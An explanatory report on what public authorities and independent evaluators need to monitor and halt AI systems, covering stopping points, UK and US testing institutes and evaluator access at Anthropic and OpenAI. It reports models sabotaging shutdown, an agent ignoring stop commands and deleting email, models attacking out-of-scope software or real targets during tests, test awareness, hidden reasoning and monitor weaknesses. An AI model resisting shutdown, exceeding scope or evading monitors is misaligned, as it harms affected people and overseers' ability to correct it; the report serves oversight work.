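# What a public authority needs to monitor and halt AI systems

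## What an overseer must know, see and be able to stop

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining AI systems from outside the companies that make them and ordering a change or a halt when a system proves dangerous. The overseer may be a government institute, a regulator or an independent evaluator with public recognition. The owner is the company or person that controls a system and can ordinarily change it or switch it off. An overseer needs people who understand the technology (technical knowledge), a current view of what the systems are doing (monitoring), and the power and practical means to halt them (interruption).

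A small accident in February 2026 shows how knowing, seeing and stopping depend on one another. Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent (an AI system that uses tools such as files, browsers and accounts to carry out tasks with little supervision), and told it to ask for approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long session to fit the model's limited memory. It began deleting her messages, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the deletions ended only when she ran to the desktop computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

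Yue could stop the deletions because she could see them, knew which computer the program was running on, and could get to it. She would have found out only afterwards if she had not been looking, and would have kept typing "stop" if she had not known which processes to end. On a train, she could only have watched on her phone, even with the same expertise. A public overseer usually cannot get to the machines either, because they belong to someone else.

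Writers on regulation list much the same requirements. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the people who review a company's material need expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. It adds that they will need real-time access to logs, because oversight is now mostly a retrospective review of what the regulated firm has chosen to supply. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' policies, gives its highest marks only to oversight bodies with guaranteed technical expertise, broad investigative powers and direct means of enforcement.

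Monitoring an AI system requires more than periodic reports. Companies can meet many of their duties under the European Union's AI Act with such reports, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a report can be accurate when it is filed and still miss what matters most about an agent's effects in the world. Telemetry, the records a running system produces about its own activity, comes closer to a live view, but even that may arrive too late for a human reader to act. Participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

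### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or an agent is built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. The weights are then stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run them. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. It takes place on servers with specialised chips, housed in data centres that supply electricity, cooling and network connections. Many companies rent this machinery from a cloud provider through a cloud account, which lets them start and stop machines remotely.

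A model only produces output, so turning its reply into an action takes a second piece of software, which engineers call scaffolding. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent as at least one model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. This voluntary guidance comes from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA).

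Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice. The program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a line of output that specifies the email tool, an address and the text of the message. The program then logs in to the mail service, sends the message and returns the result to the model, which produces the next tool request. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

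The program needs credentials to log in, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. A working agent may hold many of them. Robert Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to catalogue them before anything goes wrong: the roles under which programs run, the keys that identify programs to other services, the accounts that belong to software rather than a person, and the tokens that let one program act for another. The program and the model usually run on different firms' servers, so a company may own an agent without controlling the model it uses.

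An owner's control over a model depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its owner's or a cloud provider's machines, and users reach it over the internet. The owner can log requests, add a filter, close one customer's account or withdraw the model for everyone. When an owner publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on private machines that nobody else monitors. Those copies still work if the owner closes its own service.

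Publication is therefore the last easy point of control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades several dozen possible measures by how ready the technology is. The paper judges that limiting open release faces no technical hurdle. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that resist retraining for dangerous uses, get the lowest grade, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee control either, because thieves can copy the weights, and the paper rates weight security as needing significant effort before it works in practice.

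### Where a stop can take hold

One worry about halting advanced AI is that models may resist. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) reviews experiments in which some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Placing that instruction among the operator's standing orders, where it should carry more weight, made most of the models more likely to resist.

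Perez answers that a model's output acts on the world only through the program that executes it. If a model generates a command to disable its own off switch, the command is text that has no effect unless a program has permission to carry it out. That program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. The experiments use contrived dilemmas, and Perez cautions that they show that resistance is possible, not that it is common.

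This correction is useful because it shifts attention from the model's dispositions to who controls the permissions, which an outsider can check. But it holds only while the agent cannot reach those controls. An agent with broad permissions can use ordinary software to start a second copy of itself elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run unmonitored inference. Perez also concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

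He lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. For a public overseer, user accounts, network connections and stored copies also matter. Halting an agent at any one of these points leaves something behind.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
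| User account | The company that offers the service | The service for all other users; any new account the same person opens |
| Credential | The service that issued it, or the business using the agent | The program, which may retry or take another route; other credentials it holds |
| Model service | The model's provider | The program that called the model, with instructions already issued; copies of the weights elsewhere |
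| Cloud account | The customer and the cloud provider | The model, if another firm hosts it; the same program, restarted under another account |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity supplier | The same system at other sites |
| Chip | Chip makers and export authorities, mainly at the point of sale | Chips already sold and the models running on them |
| Network block | Internet providers, usually on a state's order | The service itself, for users abroad and for anyone who routes around the block |
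| Deletion of copies | Whoever holds each copy, or police with legal authority | Every copy that nobody has found |

The credential row does not show that agents can hand work to subordinate agents with their own credentials, so halting one agent may require action on every agent beneath it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture in which revoking one credential also invalidates all those derived from it, down the whole chain. Without such a system, cutting off a single machine may achieve little. Participants in the May 2026 workshop made that point about agents with access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

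Stopping an agent does not always stop the work it started. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Qinghua Lu (2026) of Australia's national science agency describes agents that have delegated a task, scheduled one for later, or launched a program that runs independently. In the most difficult case, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal ends, so stopping the agent triggers the activity the stop should prevent. Whoever shuts down the agent has to disable that task first, which requires a reliable record of what the agent has started. Lu therefore wants a separate verifier to check afterwards for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The shutdown does not reverse payments, sent messages or changes to records on other people's systems.

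Cutting the power is the bluntest way to stop an AI system, and it can be the worst for finding out what happened. Perez notes that it may corrupt the logs while leaving every effect outside the system in place. An overseer that expects to investigate, or to defend its decision in court, has reason to prefer a slower stop that preserves the evidence, if the danger allows it.

### Perez's four questions

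Perez treats an off switch as only one component of a stop and argues that law has to settle four things about the stop. The first is what people can interrupt, at which site, how quickly and with what side effects. The second is authority, or who may order the stop, under what conditions and over whose objection. The third is the trigger, or what evidence is enough to justify intervening. The fourth is standing, or whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

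An escalator is simple to oversee. Anyone may press the red stop button, the hazard is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, staff had monitoring but misread it. Alarms sounded, but staff in the control room attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

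With AI agents, all four answers are open to dispute. The developer, the business customer and the cloud operator can each halt only part of the system. The regulated firm often judges for itself whether the threshold for a stop has been reached, largely on evidence that only it holds and that a capable system might corrupt. When the US government restricted access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, the company plainly had the means to cut users off, but the authority, the evidence and who had the final say on safety were all in dispute.

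This scheme is most valuable for separating the authority to stop an AI system from the means to do so, which the phrase "power to stop" conflates. A regulator may be entitled to order a halt but have no technical means to carry it out, while a cloud provider that could shut the system down may have no right, or no reason, to do so. Perez coded some 1,200 recorded AI incidents and found no stop at all in about four-fifths of them, which suggests that the problem arises in practice.

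Loss of monitoring can itself be grounds for halting an AI system. Lu would halt a test once evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately, and the US agencies' guidance, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. This rule is practical for a public body because it can show that logging has stopped far more easily than it can prove what an agent is doing while logging is down.

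### Five positions of the owner

How much of this an overseer must do for itself depends on whether the owner cooperates. A cooperative owner provides nearly everything, including documents, access to the model, telemetry and the owner's means of shutting the system down. The overseer then mainly needs enough expertise to ask for the right things and notice what is missing. However, it sees only what the owner agrees to show, and only while the agreement lasts.

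Other owners obey under protest. The company still carries out the stop, so the technical controls remain available, but the overseer now needs a legal basis and evidence that will withstand a challenge. It also needs a way to check compliance, since a company that thinks an order is mistaken has reason to do only the minimum. Consent and protest can overlap in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model at the US government's request and, in Perez's account, complied under protest, although the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements.

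If an owner refuses to cooperate, perhaps because it is based in another country, the overseer loses access to both the telemetry and the company's own off switch. It then has to turn to third parties such as cloud providers, internet providers and, in some cases, the police. They can usually cut a connection or remove a machine, but they cannot repair the model and may know very little about what they are cutting off.

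An owner that does not know what its AI system is doing might be willing to help if someone could trace the system to it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing where they came from. OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests four days later. Until then, Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack and the only working means of stopping it, while OpenAI had the records that explained the attack but had not made the connection. In such a case, an overseer may help most by connecting the victim with the system's owner. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them, but these help only if the outsider has some idea which company to contact.

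Finally, an owner may know what its system is doing and want to stop it, but have lost control because the system runs on machines the owner cannot reach. Its engineers' knowledge is still valuable, but they can no longer shut the system down. The overseer must first find the hardware, which Barnett and colleagues think could be effectively impossible. If the system has stayed inside data centres, they consider shutting it down fairly straightforward. If it has spread across personal computers, they are unsure that any technical means would work, and the overseer would have to act on machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. A developer that publishes its weights deliberately creates part of this problem for the overseer, because it cannot recall downloaded copies any more than it could recall stolen ones.

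## The UK AI Security Institute: technical skill inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It examines the most capable AI models by agreement with the companies that own them, often before the public can use them. It does not seek to impose requirements on developers, according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Its record is the best evidence so far of what a government can learn from companies that cooperate.

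AISI dates its founding to November 2023. The government originally called it the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a shift towards cybersecurity. The technology secretary at the time said the institute's work would not change, and it still studies subjects well outside cybersecurity, such as how chatbots persuade people.

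### Staff, money and pay

AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and other staff came from Google DeepMind, universities and the intelligence agencies.

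The work also requires experts from outside computer science. In the summer of 2026, AISI advertised for a virologist to join the team that studies chemical and biological risks (*Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*). A programmer can get a chatbot to produce instructions for growing a virus, but only someone who has worked with viruses can judge whether the instructions are any good. Other teams study cyberattacks, the safeguards that companies put on their models, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control.

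Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many of these people, so the government tops it up. A 2026 listing on Jobsgopublic offered research scientists between £105,000 and £135,000, depending on grade. The top figure combines a base salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance". IT Jobs Watch's 2025 advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered up to £145,000, more than half of it as an allowance, and placed the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. Recruits also get things that few other public employers can offer, such as access to models that nobody outside the developer has used yet.

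Security vetting, which not every post requires, makes recruitment harder. AISI says the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten or more. That rules out many candidates in a field that hires internationally. The head of the institute's red team (the group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses) is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a job in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over companies but is short of people with such skills.

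### How the institute tests a model

Testing starts when a company provides access, usually shortly before release. The institute ran its hardest hacking test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A team that had to design its tests after the model arrived could have done very little in four days.

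For tests of a model's abilities, the company provides a version without some of its usual safeguards, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. The company can do this without handing over the weights. The testers may have only black-box access, which lets them send requests and read the answers. White-box access would also let them inspect the weights and the model's inner workings.

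The testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, since a poor result may only reflect a poor set-up. They give it tools and a large allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the institute capped one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models, and warned that the cap understated their ability. Other experiments had used up to 100 million tokens, and recent models gained most from the larger allowance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardest test in November used 73.1 million. An overseer that had the budget for only 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through and might have reported that the model could not do the task.

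The institute's red team tests a model's safeguards separately. It tries to make the public version give answers it should refuse, partly by sending it thousands of automated prompts. In spring 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature carried by The Indian Express. The team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

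The institute also tests whether a model breaks the rules when a task gives it an incentive to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers gave it a security exercise in a simulated environment and counted how often it attacked software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope software after the testers rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope.

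The institute publishes much of this. It has released a report on trends across more than 30 systems, and it gives away parts of its testing software so that other governments can run similar tests. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, six days after the company announced the model in April 2026.

### Zero Energy, a simulated company network

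To measure hacking ability, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without touching a real one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a weakness for the model to find. By May, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

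Zero Energy has no planted weakness. The institute spent five months building it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to reach the target, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

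The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, and its defences include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. The testers give it no hints and ask it to take control of the research zone by recovering the scrambled form of the zone's chief administrator's password. Each run is scored on whether the model obtains that string, and the testers also record how long the run takes and what it costs.

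Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, report these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed (an infrastructure fault ended one more) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
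| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching or responding. A standard Windows password protection was also off, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. The institute's checks also missed a router set-up mistake that let the models reach internal servers they should have had to break into first.

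These easier conditions limit what the result shows about the safety of any particular company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But the conditions are unlikely to explain why the newer models succeeded, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed the same test every time. The institute also regards its results as a minimum, since better tools, more computing power or human guidance might improve them.

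For a government, much of the value is in the advance warning. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027. That is consistent with the institute's measurements, in which recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Until open models catch up, the owners of closed models can restrict who uses this ability.

The institute's tests have also done harm. In late July 2026 it ran hacking tests with internet access, which was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost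 Control* praised the report but questioned why the institute had run such tests without better live monitoring, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* pointed out that testers, both public and private, took at least several days to notice each of that summer's incidents.

The institute no longer gives models internet access by default, and it ran Zero Energy offline. But the episode shows that a public tester also operates dangerous systems, so it needs the same live monitoring and means of stopping them that it would expect of a company.

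### Visible reasoning and test awareness

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Overseers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of a mistake or a forbidden plan. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute warned that several sources of this evidence could degrade as models improved. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are now weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

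The testers also measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. They gave models mathematics problems, did not let them show their working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the test covered mathematics, not misconduct, but the increase means that a model can now do substantial reasoning that leaves no text for an overseer to read.

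Regulators who get live access to a company's logs may therefore learn less from them than they hoped. Written reasoning remains useful for long tasks, and the institute still considers monitoring valuable where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires extended reasoning. But an overseer that relies on the chain of thought should also obtain records of what the system did from sources that don't depend on the model's own account.

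The second problem is test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. This need not change what a model does, but Anthropic, using tools that read the model's internal states, found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

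Zero Energy is fairly safe from this problem, because a model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. The problem affects tests of conduct most, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. The institute named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra findings. Incidents outside the laboratory help because they show what models do when the consequences are real. White-box tools like Anthropic's also help, but an outside overseer can use them only if the model's owner provides deeper access.

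### The American centre

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It evaluates advanced models before release and tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Its budget is about $10 million a year. The British institute's £66 million is almost nine times as much, about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times feature.

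CAISI's access also depends on the companies' consent. Leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the government, and Trump at first kept the arrangement, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. In September 2026 his administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Elon Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal monitoring teams, independent external assessments and board committees that receive the audit reports. The administration has not said how it will check compliance.

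The centre itself has been in poor shape to do so. The government fired one director within days of the appointment in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments, which Congress began asking about in August. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

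### Does testing by consent work?

The institute's access depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw. A company could shorten the testing period, withhold a model or end the arrangement, and the institute could do little except say so in public. The companies also choose who gets access. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore had to rely on what the British one published.

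Those who defend relying on companies' consent can point to the same episode. The institute got early access to a model that the public could not use, and it routinely works on versions with the safeguards off. A law that only required companies to file reports would not have given it either kind of access. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, because they get expert testing and a chance to fix faults before release.

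In the United States, CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, but it has a fraction of the British institute's funding and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing. Its experience suggests that consent is not enough to secure this kind of access. The British institute's access seems to depend at least as much on having staff whose findings the companies want.

Skill and goodwill do not give the institute the power to stop anything. If it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish its findings or go to ministers, but the company could release the model anyway. Separately, the October 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

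Testing before release also misses the period when a company is using the model internally. The institute's leaders raised this problem in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published on 30 November 2026. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning late what AI can do, Inc. Russia reports. The institute plans to propose voluntary standards on monitoring and on openness about automated research. Burnham has gone further by calling for independent verification of AI development, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Until such verification exists, evaluators who work inside the companies are better placed than government testers to learn of these models early.

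## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, as Perez records, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

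Anthropic admitted a team in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Both companies acted voluntarily and negotiated their own terms, which differ a good deal.

### What each level of access can answer

Outside evaluators long had little more than black-box access to models. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center tested early versions of it. The team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training, here used to bring out abilities a model does not ordinarily show). METR called its early work with companies informal and said it had no formal commitments on access.

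Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box tests can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but are weak evidence that it cannot. White-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and look for the causes of its behaviour. The paper also argued that auditors need a company's code, data, documents and internal test results, because they can learn little from a model's weights about how the company trained it or uses it.

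Evaluators have since obtained much of this. They can use internal documents to check whether a company's safety argument is sound. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (the risk that a model works against the people it is meant to serve) in October 2025 and could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version. It judged the cuts justified on balance, which readers of the public version could not have checked for themselves.

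Evaluators with access to logs and working systems can check whether a company's controls work as the company thinks they do. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers finished three weeks of attacks on part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators can also use training records to check whether training rewarded a model for misbehaving, and staff can tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

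Access to unreleased models matters most for measuring how fast models are improving. Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, which could include unreleased models, put the figure at 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The margin of error covers both numbers, but the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have attributed the change to a single jump.

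### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

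Anthropic withholds details of its architecture for fear of leaks, because evaluators may also work for rival companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment really needs them. The six evaluators work separately from their METR colleagues, who cannot see this work even if they have other projects with Anthropic. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

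Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Such comments are useful because readers who learn that a conclusion has lost its main evidence can trust it less, even without seeing the evidence. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's redactions in March 2026, when it compared the full text of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version and assessed the stated reasons for each cut (METR 2026).

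These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

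METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators examine narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and will not need approval.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with the four organisations on 16 November, and each organisation has a different task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the September White House accord.

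Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers and had already tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before their release. It will now examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for all four assessors at length.

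METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that specialises in reading the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

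| Arrangement | Task and size | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Internal tools comparable to those of the company's risk teams; staff may talk freely outside a few excluded subjects | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
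| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI may redact confidential material and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, test results and safety documents; researchers who can provide context | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
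| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can request a delay from the other assessors as well as METR. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

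Many safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

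A narrow task can still produce a useful answer, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test. But an assessor confined to one training run cannot discover problems in another. None of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, while Anthropic's agreement allows METR to check whether Anthropic keeps its own.

### What the evaluators have found

Most of the published findings come from projects that began before these agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

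In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR updated its review to account for them. A company's own staff could have raised the same objection, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and was always escorted. They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's agents, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring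 system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

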